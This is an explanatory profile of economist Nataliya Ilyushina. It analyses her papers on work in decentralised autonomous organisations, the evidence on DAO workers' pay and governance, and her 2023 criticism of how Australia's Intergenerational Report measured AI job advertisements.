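# Nataliya Ilyushina: her economics of digital work and her public commentary

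## Who is Nataliya Ilyushina, and what is her training?

Nataliya Ilyushina is an economist who studies how people work in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members govern these online organisations by voting, and programs on a blockchain carry out the rules. Her main work on the subject is a pair of papers from 2022 and 2023. She has also commented publicly on artificial intelligence, working hours and interest rates.

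### Education

Ilyushina has a Bachelor of Economics from Moscow State University and a Master of Economics from the University of Melbourne. She also has a double master's degree in professional accounting and commerce, and a PhD in economics, from RMIT University in Melbourne. Her author profile on The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, lists all five qualifications but dates only the PhD, to 2020. Searches under two spellings of her name found no record of the thesis, its subject or its supervisors.

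Her formal training is in economics and business, and none of her five qualifications is a computing degree. She mostly asks an economist's questions about DAOs, such as how they affect labour markets, skills and the wellbeing of the people who work in them.

### Blockchains, tokens and votes

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers, with no central owner. Customers trust a bank to keep its own ledger honestly, whereas anyone who runs the right software can hold a full copy of a blockchain. New transactions are added in batches called blocks, and each block contains a short digital fingerprint computed from the block before it. If someone altered an old payment, that block's fingerprint would no longer match the one stored in the next block, so the other computers would reject the altered copy. Bitcoin uses a blockchain mainly to record payments. Later blockchains,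 most notably Ethereum, can also store and run general-purpose programs, which DAOs depend on.

Such a program, called a smart contract, carries out agreed rules automatically. For example, two people might agree that one will pay the other once both have approved a piece of work. The program holds the money and releases it when both approve, without a bank clerk or a lawyer in between. It runs exactly as written, including any mistakes, such as a wrong payment amount.

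A DAO issues governance tokens, which are tradable digital units that give their holders a vote. Members buy them to vote on how the organisation runs and what it spends, as RMIT explained in an article on a proposed Melbourne DAO. Votes are usually counted per token rather than per person, much as shareholders vote by share, so members can gain more influence by buying more tokens.

In April 2022 the RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub, one of the two centres where Ilyushina has worked, published a report by Max Parasol suggesting a DAO for Docklands, a Melbourne district that had suffered badly from pandemic lockdowns and the move to hybrid working. Suppose the DAO existed, and local shopkeepers and residents held 1,000 tokens between them (the numbers here are invented). A café owner proposes spending $5,000 from the common fund on a night market. The rules require votes from at least 400 tokens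 and a simple majority in favour. After a week, holders have cast 260 tokens for the market and 190 against. The smart contract counts the votes and, because both conditions are met, sends the money to the organiser without a treasurer's signature.

If a property company with another 300 tokens votes against it, the count becomes 260 to 490 and the market proposal fails, no matter how many individual shopkeepers wanted it.

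Real DAOs are often less automatic than this. Many hold the vote on an ordinary website and then rely on a small group of trusted members to release the money by hand. Autonomy is as much an ambition as a fact, and how autonomous a particular DAO is needs to be checked case by case.

Interest in DAOs grew very quickly just before Ilyushina's first paper on them. According to RMIT, they had more than 1.6 million users worldwide at the end of 2021, up from 13,000 at the start of that year. Digital currencies in general boomed that year. The figure shows how many people had some stake in a DAO, but not how many earned anything from one, since a person can buy a governance token as a speculation and never vote or do any work.

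### Where labour economics comes in

If a vote releases $5,000 for a night market, somebody still has to find the traders, book the site, put up the stalls and clear up afterwards, and somebody else has to judge whether they did it properly. Labour economics studies how such work is supplied, hired, paid and organised. Labour economists ask why someone takes one job rather than another, how many hours they will work at a given wage, who pays for training, and how to reward effort that the person paying cannot see.

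Most of the answers come from firms, where it is fairly clear who the employer and staff are. Ilyushina is interested in how the questions change when neither is clear. The field has also long included unpaid work, such as cooking and childcare, and she has published on that too.

### Her posts at RMIT

The dated sources for her post run from August 2023 to July 2024. In August 2023, RMIT published *No jobs in AI*, a notice offering her comments on how official statistics treat AI. It described her as a research fellow at the Blockchain Innovation Hub and the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). She gave the same two affiliations in a journal article that December. RMIT listed them again in February 2024 in *RBA’s “new look” meetings could mean more drastic rate increases*, which offered her as an expert on interest rates and inflation.

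In May 2024, a conference speaker page, Terrapinn's *Nataliya Ilyushina* (2024), listed her as a research fellow at RMIT and as a speaker in two sessions on AI and other emerging technology. The latest dated source is from 13 July 2024, when the interview podcast Talking Tech (2024) introduced her as Research Fellow (Advanced) at the Hub. The introduction didn't mention ADM+S, but it was short, so the omission is weak evidence that she had left. Her undated profile on The Conversation lists her at RMIT to the "present". It is therefore unclear whether she still holds either post in late 2026.

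The Hub belongs to the social sciences more than to engineering. RMIT's *Research for Real-world Impact* lists blockchain innovation as one of four areas on which the university's economists concentrate, alongside international development, behavioural economics and what the university calls societal economics. On his RMIT staff page, *Darcy Allen*, the Hub's deputy director describes helping to design business models for "web3", a loose term for online services built on blockchains, and lists four books and 25 peer-reviewed papers. Their topics include web3 governance and token "airdrops", in which a project gives tokens away, usually to attract or reward users. These topics mainly concern how people use the software to organise and trade with one another.

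The clearest funding record is for a single project, the Docklands study. McDonald (2022), in *RMIT Proposes ‘Docklands DAO’ to Help Melbourne Precinct Recover From Pandemic*, reported that it was the second of five reports on a "digital CBD" (central business district) commissioned by the Victorian Higher Education State Investment Fund. At about the time Ilyushina began publishing on DAOs, the Hub was therefore doing publicly funded applied work on a problem the state wanted solved.

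ADM+S is larger and more mixed. The "ARC" in its full name is the Australian Research Council, the federal agency that funds it. Automated decision-making is the use of software, including AI, to make or support decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants or flagging welfare claims for review. ADM+S Centre's *Research Fellows* includes people at Monash, Swinburne, Sydney, UNSW and QUT as well as RMIT, and lists the centre's fields as the humanities, social sciences, law and regulation, design, technology and policy.

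DAOs relate fairly directly to the centre's work, because a smart contract that pays a worker only if a task passes some check is making a decision about a person. Ilyushina was not the only person at the centre working on them. ADM+S Centre's *Dr Kelsie Nabben* describes an ethnographer at its RMIT node who studies DAOs and blockchains together with large language models, treating them all as algorithmic systems that raise questions of security and accountability. Nabben studies how the social and technical parts of such systems interact, while Ilyushina studies the labour market around them.

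Her biographies vary in how they describe that subject. RMIT's notice of August 2023 put DAOs and automated decision-making first. Terrapinn's speaker page mentioned neither by name and described her as investigating "contemporary organisational structures" and the effects of gender and task allocation on staff. Some of this is tailoring for an audience, and the page's claim that her work "delivers strategies" is promotion rather than a research finding. But her one article outside the blockchain field shows that gender and task allocation are real interests of hers.

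### Publications

Her traceable academic output is small, at three journal articles:

- an essay of 2022 in the *Journal of the British Blockchain Association*, on how work in a DAO differs from work in a firm;
- a paper of 2023 in the same journal, on what researchers knew about the people who work for DAOs;
- an article of December 2023 in the *Australian Economic Review*, on parents' unpaid work and their mental health.

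The third, *Redefining Parent's Unpaid Labour* (Ilyushina, 2023), is about housework and wellbeing rather than blockchains. It starts from a puzzle: earlier studies of the subject, especially among parents, had found either a negative link or no clear link. Ilyushina cites a 1994 study by Glass and Fujimoto that associated more time on housework with more depression, and a 1999 study by Bird that traced women's higher distress to their disproportionate share of the chores.

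She suggests that "housework" combines activities with opposite effects. As a hypothetical example, if an hour of one chore lowered a parent's score on a wellbeing scale by one point and an hour of another raised it by one, a researcher who counted only total hours would find no effect for a parent who did equal amounts of both. Measuring the chores separately would show both effects.

To separate tasks in this way, Ilyushina used the Household, Income and Labour Dynamics in Australia (HILDA) survey, which interviews members of the same households each year. HILDA records time spent on "errands" separately from time spent on "housework", and she treats errands as the more routine of the two. She cites earlier findings that household work is highly repetitive, more so than paid work, and lists this first among the features that might cause distress. She found that the two categories are associated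 with parents' mental health in different ways, and concluded that policymakers should target the groups of tasks that do the most harm.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. An association does not show which way the influence runs. Parents who are already low may struggle to get through their errands, and a parent without a partner may have both more errands and more strain. The two categories also do little to isolate particular tasks, since each combines several. The article does support the point that a total of hours under one heading can hide what a researcher is looking for.

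It also shows an interest in labour that the usual job categories miss, which fits with her DAO work but does not predate any of it. Citing Bird and Ross, she notes that housework would be the largest occupation if statisticians classified it as one.

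## How does she think work in a DAO differs from work in a firm?

Ilyushina thinks a DAO combines the roles of owner, manager and worker, which a firm usually keeps separate. She set out the idea in April 2022 in *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations* (Ilyushina and MacDonald, 2022), a short essay with Trent MacDonald, a colleague at the RMIT Blockchain Innovation Hub. They call DAO work a hybrid of ownership, traditional employment, freelancing and volunteering. A member holds tokens, as an owner does, but may also propose a project and vote on it, which is a manager's job, and then carry out part of it, paid or unpaid.

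Members also choose their own hours, from occasional tasks to a full working week if the DAO wants that much work from them. They can work for several DAOs at once. In early 2022, the largest contributor listed on DeepDAO, a site that tracks these organisations, belonged to more than a hundred DAOs.

In their essay, Ilyushina and MacDonald ask how well some standard theories from labour economics fit a DAO, and conclude that none describes it fully. *Open Problems in DAOs*, a 2023 list of research questions, refers readers to the essay as a review of the emerging field. The essay contains no new data, so its claims are best read as hypotheses, some of which can now be compared with evidence.

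### From a token to a job

A newcomer usually starts by buying a token, and can then vote and join the discussion forum. There is little chance of pay at this stage, though a member who takes part regularly may receive some free tokens in an airdrop. Members who have built a reputation may move on to bounties, which are small, separate tasks for which a DAO pays a fixed reward. Each bounty adds to the member's reputation and knowledge of that DAO. The last step is a part-time or full-time position, usually in the DAO's core business, such as writing software for a DAO that runs a financial service. Ilyushina and MacDonald describe these positions as often well paid, but relatively rare and hard to get.

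*CIP-3*, a proposal to members of Cryptex, a DAO that builds financial products, shows how the last step can work. Cryptex tends to favour a record of commitment to the project over an impressive CV. A volunteer posts a proposal, and members discuss it for at least four days, then vote. If enough of them take part and approve, the volunteer starts a two-month trial on full salary. The suggested salaries were $50,000 to $100,000 a year for junior staff and $120,000 to $150,000 for senior staff.

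The same rules give the existing core team many of a boss's powers. It can veto a hiring vote that it considers malicious, it must approve any salary above the normal range, and it votes on dismissals. These powers are hard to reconcile with the essay's description of DAOs as having little formal hierarchy and no bosses. Cryptex adapted its rules from those of SushiSwap, a DAO that runs a cryptocurrency exchange, so the arrangement may not be unique to Cryptex.

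Bounties may also be a poor route to a job in software development, which the essay gives as an example of a steady DAO job. *Open Problems in DAOs* (2023) warns that bounties often suit continuing software work badly, because developers do so much of their learning at the start. A bounty pays for the repair but not for the weeks spent understanding the code.

### Paying to learn

Ilyushina and MacDonald compare this unpaid start to schooling. In the two-period schooling model, a person pays for education in the first period and earns more because of it in the second. Because money in hand could earn interest, the person divides the later pay premium by (1 + r), where r is the interest rate, and invests if the result is at least the cost of the education. In a DAO, a newcomer invests tokens and the time spent learning how the organisation works and earning its trust, and in return gets access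 to paid work.

In an example with invented numbers, a newcomer spends $200 on tokens and works 100 unpaid hours, valued at $30 each, for a total cost of $3,200. A year later the newcomer earns $3,500 more than they otherwise would have. At 5% interest, the extra earnings are worth $3,500 / 1.05 = $3,333 today, so joining is worthwhile. At 15%, they are worth $3,043, which is less than the cost of joining.

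Both sums hold only if the paid work is certain to arrive. If the chance of getting it is 50%, the expected premium drops to $1,750, which is worth $1,667 today at a 5% discount rate, or about half the cost. To break even at those odds, the newcomer would need a premium of $6,720. At the original premium, the chance of getting the work would have to be 96%. Ilyushina and MacDonald acknowledge that early pay is unlikely and steady jobs are rare, but they leave both facts out of the model.

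Given that risk, pay alone is a poor explanation of why people join. Some may hope to sell their tokens at a profit, which would recover part of the cost but not the hours they worked. Others may like the project. In *On costly signalling in DAOs*, Allen, Potts and two colleagues (2024) observe that many people who work with DAOs care about a shared purpose and are willing to forgo immediate income. All four are at the same RMIT hub as Ilyushina and cite her work.

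### Skills that only one DAO wants

Human capital is the skills and knowledge that raise what a worker can produce. Economists call it firm-specific if it is useful to only one employer. Firm-specific skills put workers in a weak bargaining position. If someone produces $60 an hour for the employer whose systems they know, but would produce only $40 anywhere else, the employer can keep them for a little over $40.

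Ilyushina and MacDonald argue that DAO members keep their bargaining power, even though they have to acquire the specific knowledge before anyone pays them, because they can build up knowledge in several DAOs at once. If the worker has also learned how a second DAO works and is worth $55 an hour there, the first may have to offer about $55 to keep them. They add that an experienced contributor is hard to replace because every DAO is unusual and the pool of workers is small.

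This works for people who have already made both investments. A second unpaid apprenticeship might cost another $3,200, and the worker can't spend those hours on the first. In a small market, the worker also has fewer rival DAOs to turn to.

Portable records could give workers outside options more easily. Dework, a marketplace for bounties that Allen and colleagues describe, issues a digital receipt for each completed task, listing the task, the DAO and the reviewer. If other DAOs trust these receipts, workers can use a reputation earned in one DAO to find work in others. Ilyushina and MacDonald's argument is therefore plausible for established contributors but much weaker for newcomers, who have no receipts and no second DAO to work for.

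### Can shared ownership replace supervision?

In a firm, employees may prefer to do less work for the same wage, and their employer cannot always tell how hard they are working. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Ilyushina and MacDonald argue that a DAO removes both causes of the problem. Its workers also own it, so their aims do not conflict with the organisation's, and its open records show what each of them has contributed. Of the essay's claims, this one most needs testing.

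Suppose one member of a DAO with 1,000 equal owners gives up a Saturday, which they value at $100, to do work that adds $1,000 to the DAO's value. The member gains $1 and the other owners share $999. After counting the lost Saturday, the group is $900 better off but the member is $99 worse off, so they would not do the work if ownership were their only incentive. Every other member faces the same choice. This is the free-rider problem, which Freeman, Kruse and Blasi (2008) also call the "1/N problem" in *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism*, where N is the number of people who share the gain. In a partnership of two, the same member would keep $500, so shared ownership is a strong incentive in a small group but becomes very weak as the number of owners grows.

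The open records are of limited help in judging work because they show payments and votes, but not how hard anyone worked or whether their code will fail later. Ilyushina and MacDonald point out that DAOs also track participation in forums and often base rewards on it. But posts are easy to produce, and people whose pay depends on posting have a reason to post more. SourceCred, one of the tools that Allen and colleagues describe, scores members on measures such as engagement and length of membership. Coordinape instead has members vote on how to divide a working group's pay, which lets them consider quality but may also reward popularity. Allen and colleagues agree that transparency reduces principal-agent problems, but they think it is still hard for a DAO to judge a worker's true quality, partly because many workers use pseudonyms.

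The essay also describes a DAO as a small democracy in which everyone's vote counts, which would let members direct the work together. But Hsieh reports in *Are decentralised platforms really about to deliver a world without bosses?* that less than 1% of addresses control more than 80% of the voting rights in the average DAO. That average DAO had 5,024 members, of whom 709 voted and 10 made proposals.

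Addresses are an imperfect guide to people because one person can control several, and an exchange can hold many customers' tokens at one. In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Born, Gati and colleagues linked around half or more of the holdings in four protocols to exchanges or to the protocols themselves. Counting votes cast avoids much of this problem, and votes are still concentrated among a few voters. Tchuente (2026), in *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance*, studied 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022, when Ilyushina and MacDonald were writing, and found that in the median DAO and quarter, the three largest voters cast 89% of the voting power.

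The voting rules are partly the cause. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 large DAOs, 36 of which require members to register their tokens before voting. In 32 of those 36, members had registered less than half of the eligible tokens. Fifteen DAOs also require members to lock their tokens for a period when they register. This is especially hard on workers paid in tokens, because they can't vote with tokens they sell to cover the rent.

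Many DAOs let members hand their votes to a delegate, which creates a new principal-agent problem between the member and the delegate. According to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), 16 delegates together held more than half of the delegated voting power in Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and 13 did in Compound, a lending service. Hsieh worries more about "whales", the holders of very large stakes, because members can take their votes back from a delegate but have no control over a whale. Owners' interests also differ. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* describes how whales could buy enough votes to profit in the short term at the expense of smaller holders.

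Members also have limited attention. Tchuente found that a 10% rise in proposals was associated with about 11% more active voters in quarters with up to about nine proposals, but only about 6% more in busier quarters. This suggests that members won't check every piece of work just because the records are open. It doesn't prove that the workload kept people away, since a busy quarter may also be one with a dispute.

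Sinclair Davidson, another RMIT economist, argues in *Can DAOs Innovate Governance beyond Hierarchies?* (2024) that DAOs must suppress agency costs to survive as a distinct kind of organisation. Agency costs are what an organisation spends on aligning people's interests, plus what it loses when those interests still diverge. Ilyushina and MacDonald treat low agency costs as a result of a DAO's design, but Davidson regards whether DAOs can achieve them as an open empirical question. He points out that firms can assign a decision to whoever has the relevant knowledge. A vote of all token holders does not do this, and the voters may have little reason to inform themselves.

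The essay has a good defence. A DAO does not have to rely on ownership alone, because a bounty pays the worker directly for a finished task and the $1 comes on top. Colleagues can also do some of the supervising. Freeman and colleagues used a survey of workers at more than 300 worksites in 14 companies with group incentive pay. Most workers said they could detect colleagues who shirked, and where more people acted against shirking, workers reported that their co-workers worked harder. Davidson himself thinks strong community values probably reduce conflicts of aims in DAOs. Even concentrated ownership can help, since an owner with a 20% stake would gain $200 from that Saturday's work and so has a reason to make sure somebody does it.

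This supports a more modest claim than the essay's. The employees in the survey belonged to an established workplace, whereas a pseudonymous contributor to dozens of DAOs is harder to watch and has less at stake in each. The multiple memberships that protect a worker's bargaining power therefore weaken the case for shared ownership as a substitute for supervision. If a few large owners do the monitoring, the DAO begins to resemble a company with controlling shareholders. Shared ownership and open records may well reduce the principal-agent problem in a small DAO whose tasks are easy to check, but there is much less reason to expect this in a large one.

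### Pseudonyms and carers

Ilyushina and MacDonald think pseudonyms may limit economic discrimination, which occurs when an employer pays two workers differently although they have the same abilities and add the same value. If DAO members know a colleague only by an invented name and a picture, they cannot pay that person less because of sex or race, and have to judge the work.

A pseudonym protects workers only while they keep it, and they may have to give it up to get the better jobs. Two applicants who replied to Cryptex's hiring proposal gave what appear to be full names and described their careers, and one mentioned a fiancé. Pseudonyms also make degrees and references harder to use. Allen and colleagues describe workers who show that they belong by keeping up with the community's memes and posting constantly in its channels. A DAO that hires on those signals could shut out capable people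 who lack the time to do this, whatever their sex or race.

In the essay, Ilyushina and MacDonald worry most about carers. DAO work comes without leave or other job security, so a parent who has to stop for a while may lose out. Ilyushina and MacDonald suggest this as one possible reason why men outnumbered women by almost seven to one in a survey by Gitcoin and Bankless, two organisations in the field. They also say that flexible hours might attract carers, but do not say which effect is larger.

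Their schooling model gives some reason for pessimism. Suppose the newcomer in the earlier example has to pay $15 an hour for childcare during the 100 unpaid hours. Joining then costs $4,700 instead of $3,200, well above the $3,333 that the later premium is worth. Working under a pseudonym does not help a parent who cannot afford the unpaid stage.

### What she told job seekers

In September 2022 Ilyushina presented the idea to job seekers in an article for Cointelegraph Magazine, a cryptocurrency publication. The article, which has $300,000 in its headline, says some people earned up to that much from DAO work in 2021 and cites SushiSwap's hiring guidelines as the source. Hiring guidelines show what an organisation is prepared to pay, so they are weaker evidence of earnings than pay records.

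The headline figure had some basis, but it was near the top of the pay scale and applied to the rarest step on the path. Blockworks' *SushiSwap DAO Budgets $5.2M, With 82% Going to Salaries* quotes a member who objected to paying $300,000 a year per employee. Pay elsewhere was far lower. Index Coop, another DAO, proposed a standard $8,000 to $10,000 a month, or $96,000 to $120,000 a year, plus tokens. Cryptex's normal range stopped at $150,000.

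The article also included legal cautions, and the earlier essay had described DAO employment as largely unregulated because the legal position of DAOs was uncertain. Pahari and colleagues note that a few places, such as Wyoming and the Cayman Islands, now let a DAO register as a legal entity, but that there is still no widely accepted legal definition of one. Someone who works for an unregistered DAO may therefore find it hard to establish who their employer is, or whom to pursue if they aren't paid.

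## What did she find was known about the people who work for DAOs?

In early 2023 nobody knew how many people worked for DAOs, who they were or what they typically earned. That is the main conclusion of Ilyushina's single-author paper *Work for Decentralised Autonomous Organisation*, published in June 2023. She reviewed the existing data that might be used to test the 2022 essay's ideas, and the difficulties of collecting more, but collected no new data herself.

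### Members are not workers

Ilyushina starts from a count of 6.4 million DAO members, taken from the tracking site DeepDAO. She writes that the number who earned money from DAO work could be anything from zero to 6.4 million. She still compares the total with Norway's smaller labour force. The comparison is misleading, because a labour force includes only people who have a job or want one.

In a 2022 post, DeepDAO explained that it counts potential voters, some of them only because they hold tokens. About 400,000 of the 1.6 million it then listed had ever voted or made a proposal, and even that figure doesn't show how many people worked for DAOs.

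The growth in membership is also hard to interpret. Ilyushina reports that DAOs had been gaining 100,000 to 200,000 members a month. At that rate they would have added at most 2.8 million in the 14 months after the end of 2021, but DeepDAO's total rose by 4.8 million. In a 2022 post, DeepDAO said it covered voters on Ethereum and would add other blockchains later that year, so part of the rise probably came from wider coverage.

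### Who counts as a worker?

Statisticians usually treat someone as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the past week. Ilyushina argues that this test suits only the rarest kind of DAO work, the continuing paid job. Most people on the path to such a job are still posting in forums without pay or completing an occasional bounty. Some DAOs offer no continuing jobs; dOrg, for example, hires only casual staff.

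Suppose a contributor spends ten unpaid hours a week in a DAO's forum and completes one two-day bounty a month. A survey about the past week would count this person as employed by the DAO in only one week out of four, because the forum hours are unpaid.

Her criticism goes a little too far, because the test requires only one hour of work. Casual staff and bounty workers pass it in any week when they do paid work. The test does leave out unpaid work, and it counts irregular work only if that work happens to fall in the week measured.

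She proposes counting any active member or contributor as a DAO worker, with or without pay or a formal arrangement, following a broader idea in economics that any productive activity is work. She distinguishes a newcomer's unpaid stage from volunteering because volunteers act largely out of altruism, while newcomers are trying to build a reputation, even if many also believe in the project.

She does not say how active a member has to be to count as a worker. If one vote is enough, all 400,000 of DeepDAO's active participants in 2022 were workers. That seems too broad, since voting at an annual meeting doesn't make a shareholder an employee. The number could be far smaller if the threshold is several hours a week. A survey could ask about hours, tasks and pay separately, so that other researchers could apply their own definitions. A 2022 Governance Learning Forum survey of 109 people, which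 Ilyushina also reviews, partly did this by offering respondents several levels of involvement, from "DAO lurker" to core team.

### The 2021 survey

The best data she could find came from the 2021 survey by the DAOs Gitcoin and Bankless, which the 2022 essay had also cited. By her account, 422 people from 233 DAOs responded. Of those who gave their gender, 79% were men and 11% women, and most respondents were between 20 and 40. About 15% earned $5,000 to $10,000 a month from DAOs and about 4% earned more, but most did not appear to earn a living wage. About 63% had health insurance through a current employer or a family plan.

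Ilyushina gives the number of DAOs as 233, but the survey's slides, *The New Coordination Frontier* (2021), and its announcement, Bankless' *The Ultimate DAO Report*, both give 223. She also gives the number of respondents as 442 in one place. These look like typing errors, and neither affects her argument.

A larger gap in the data is that only 256 people answered the questions on age and gender. The slides suggest that this was the number who took the second part of a two-part survey. About 39% of the original respondents didn't take that part, and they may have differed from those who did.

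Ilyushina thinks the sample is too small for most economic research. She bases this on the number of people needed for a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. She estimates that a simple regression with four age groups and two genders needs at least around 100 people, and that adding the survey's nine earnings bands raises the minimum to between 170 and 280. For each characteristic, every category after the first is another quantity to estimate, so adding the earnings bands raises the total from four to twelve.

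By that standard, 256 people are plenty for the first regression and about enough for the second, but some subgroups are small. If 11% of the 256 were women, there were about 28 of them, or three for each earnings band. Even in a perfectly random sample, the shares of women and men earning over $5,000 a month would have to differ by roughly 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, so a survey of this size could miss a substantial pay gap.

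This was not a random sample, however, so recruiting more people in the same way would have reduced the random error but not the bias. Bankless and Gitcoin supplied more respondents than any other DAO. Most respondents lived in China, according to the slides, yet the organisers left out answers written in Chinese. Ilyushina noticed that the list of 290 cities included both "HK" and "Hong Kong", so the geographical spread was probably narrower than it looked. The organisers said they could not guarantee that the results represented all DAOs.

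### How many people lived on DAO income?

Ilyushina's two descriptions of this result seem to conflict. Early in the paper, she writes that about half of the respondents relied on DAO work as their primary source of income. Later she writes that about half did not rely on it, and that 55% of those who did also had other income.

The slides show that both figures come from the same breakdown. DAO work was not the primary source of income for 189 people. Another 104 relied on it but had other sources too, and 85 had no other income. If each person gave only one answer, 378 people responded. Half of them did not rely mainly on DAOs, and 55% of the other half also had income from elsewhere.

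The later passage is more useful because it separates people who relied partly on DAOs from those who relied on them entirely. Only 85 of the 378, or 22%, lived on DAO income alone. The organisers likewise listed among their main findings that DAOs were not a reliable source of income. They had asked when conditions were favourable, before the boom in digital currencies ended in 2022.

### Four obstacles to a better survey

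Ilyushina wants academics to run a large survey of DAO workers and identifies four difficulties.

The first difficulty is reaching people who work for DAOs. Survey companies usually draw on lists of people who have agreed to take part, and few of those people belong to a DAO. If 6.4 million members were spread evenly among the world's eight billion people, a survey of 10,000 would include about eight of them. Surveys of the general population can answer other questions. Another DAO, Metis, surveyed 1,112 Americans and found that almost half were open to working for a DAO, but this result doesn't describe the people who already do.

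DAOs also have no location, whereas survey companies and official statistics agencies work country by country. An Australian survey company would find Australian members, and nobody knows whether their experience is typical.

There is also no census of the people who work for DAOs, which researchers would normally use to check a sample. In a national survey, if women make up half of the country's adults but a third of the respondents, researchers can give each woman's answers more weight. DeepDAO can count token holders and voters from blockchain records, but those records do not include age, sex, hours or wages. If half of the respondents to a DAO survey were American, a researcher could not tell whether Americans did half of the work or were just easier to reach.

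The last obstacle is that many members use pseudonyms and do not want to reveal who they are. This could make them more candid, and it spares researchers from storing names. But one person may have several accounts and answer more than once. It is also unclear whether a participant may sign a consent form with a nickname.

She proposes running the survey through Discord, a chat service that many DAOs use as their main meeting place. Researchers could advertise in the public channels, then send questions or hold interviews by private message. Members would already know the platform and could keep their pseudonyms. The 2021 survey supports this choice, since its respondents used Discord more than any other communication tool.

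Discord would make DAO workers much easier to reach, wherever they live, but researchers would not know whether the people who answered were typical. Workers who post every day would be more likely to see an open invitation there than those who write code quietly or have already left. Researchers could improve on this by choosing DAOs at random from DeepDAO's list, but they would still have no complete list of the workers inside each one.

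Discord would not prevent repeat answers either, and these could distort the results. Suppose 400 people take part, 50 of whom work full-time for DAOs. Each full-timer answers from accounts in three DAOs, while everyone else answers once. The researcher receives 500 responses, 150 of them from full-timers, and reports that 30% of DAO workers are full-time, when the true share is 12.5%. Ilyushina notes that repeat participants are easier to spot in interviews, but interviews are slow, which makes a large sample harder to get.

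### What researchers have learned since

Other researchers agreed that the gap existed. *Open Problems in DAOs* asks how many people work for DAOs and what they do, and calls for a "rigorous global survey". It cites Ilyushina's 2022 essay rather than the 2023 paper. One of its many authors, Jason Potts, had advised her on the 2023 paper, so the agreement is not entirely independent.

Merk, Lotti and colleagues (2026) give the fullest answer so far in *A workers' inquiry in Decentralised Autonomous Organisations*. They say that the empirical research Ilyushina had called for did not exist. They interviewed 21 DAO contributors online and held a three-hour focus group with 17 more. Together, the 38 participants had worked in over 50 DAOs. The researchers also asked each participant to rate how well familiar labels, such as "startup" or "freelancer", described DAOs and their own role.

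No two people gave the same ratings, which fits Ilyushina's view of DAO work as a hybrid. They tended to see DAOs as a mix of cooperative and service provider, and themselves as learners, open-source contributors and freelancers. Most said money was not their main reason for joining. They valued the flexible hours and talented colleagues.

Participants generally earned less than they would have in conventional jobs, except for those who had come from the arts. One compared the role to a "next level internship". Merk and colleagues contrast this with media portrayals of DAO work, citing Ilyushina's own $300,000 article as an example. Some contributors spent about 12 hours a week on calls to coordinate work before doing any of it. Some refused to be paid in a DAO's own tokens, and all preferred stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value against ordinary money.

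Only one person was a full-time employee. Most were contractors or had an informal arrangement, sometimes no more than a chat message describing the work, and all of them were unsure of their legal status. To make the work more secure, participants suggested shared funds for sick leave or unemployment, and wider use of outside organisations that formally employ contributors and handle their taxes and benefits.

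These findings describe committed insiders. Merk and colleagues recruited through their own networks and an open call on X, and favoured interviewees with more than two years in the industry. They report that 81% contributed over 40 hours a week and 4.8% had formal employment contracts. Those percentages match 17 and 1 out of 21, so they seem to cover only the interviewees. People who tried DAO work, earned nothing and left are largely absent, so average pay among everyone who tries it could be lower still. The evidence is also older than its publication date, because the team had already summarised its proposals in a 2023 paper.

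No large survey of DAO workers appears to exist as of late 2026. *Challenges of DAOs in decentralized science* (Weidener and Boltz, 2025) draws on interviews with ten founders and long-term contributors at DAOs that support scientific research. The University of Innsbruck's undated page *Research on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* invites DAO members to take an anonymous online survey, but the survey seems to have produced no published results.

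Blockchain records offer a partial substitute. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes an analysis of 872 DAOs in which researchers identified contributors from public traces, such as who administered a DAO's voting page or created its programs. Contributors had enough votes, on average, to decide matters by themselves in only 7.5% of the DAOs. This method needs no questionnaire and gives direct evidence of whether workers control the organisations they work for. But it misses people who leave no such traces, such as translators and forum moderators, and it cannot show how many hours anyone works.

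### More members, less activity

The membership count has kept rising. By about early 2025, DeepDAO was tracking some 11.3 million token holders and 3.3 million active voters. The voter count includes people who voted only once. Turnout in any one vote is far lower, and *Slaying the Dragon* cites one estimate of 1 to 2% of eligible voters and another of about 6%.

But activity has fallen in at least some of the best-known DAOs. DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025* reports that the number of proposals fell by 60 to 90% in a year at six of them, including Uniswap and Aave. The typical number of voters fell at five of the six. The number of votes cast rose, which suggests that more members were delegating their tokens. Proposals are only a rough guide to employment, but many DAOs use them to approve spending and hire staff.

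Investors and founders have also become disillusioned with DAOs, as Weiss reported in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (2026), though some expect a new version to do better. In October 2026 members of Abracadabra, a DAO that once held over $6 billion, voted to wind it down. The proposal passed on the second attempt, after the DAO cut the minimum turnout from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth only about $26,000 (Harrison, *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, 2026).

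## What has she said in public about AI, working hours and interest rates?

Ilyushina has complained that the usual statistics miss DAO workers. She made a similar complaint about AI in August 2023, when the Australian government released its Intergenerational Report, which projects the economy and the budget over 40 years.

### The graph she criticised

In a comment RMIT offered to journalists on the day of the release, Ilyushina objected to a graph that she said showed no growth in job advertisements in AI and cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet).

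She argued that statisticians could easily measure a factory machine because it has a price and appears on a balance sheet. Digital technology also changes how a firm organises its work, which is very hard to measure. Standard measures therefore miss some of its effects. A government that relies on them may spend too little on teaching digital skills, or underestimate how much the technology has raised productivity. This especially worried her because earlier government statements had blamed slow productivity growth on firms' slow adoption of new technology.

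She seems to have misread the graph. The charts that fit her description are in the productivity chapter of the Australian Treasury's *Intergenerational Report 2023*, which also includes the discussion of measurement she mentions. They plot the share of job advertisements listing cloud or AI skills in Australia and the United States. Treasury wrote beside them that the share had "increased strongly over recent years", although Australia was still behind the United States.

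The charts closely resemble earlier work by two Treasury economists, Bahar and Lane (2022). For *How dispersed are new technologies in the Australian job market?*, they searched about 8.5 million online advertisements from 2012 to 2020. The share that mentioned at least one of 29 emerging technologies rose from 4% to 7%. The share listing AI skills was roughly flat in 2020, the last year of their data. Ilyushina may have been thinking of that year.

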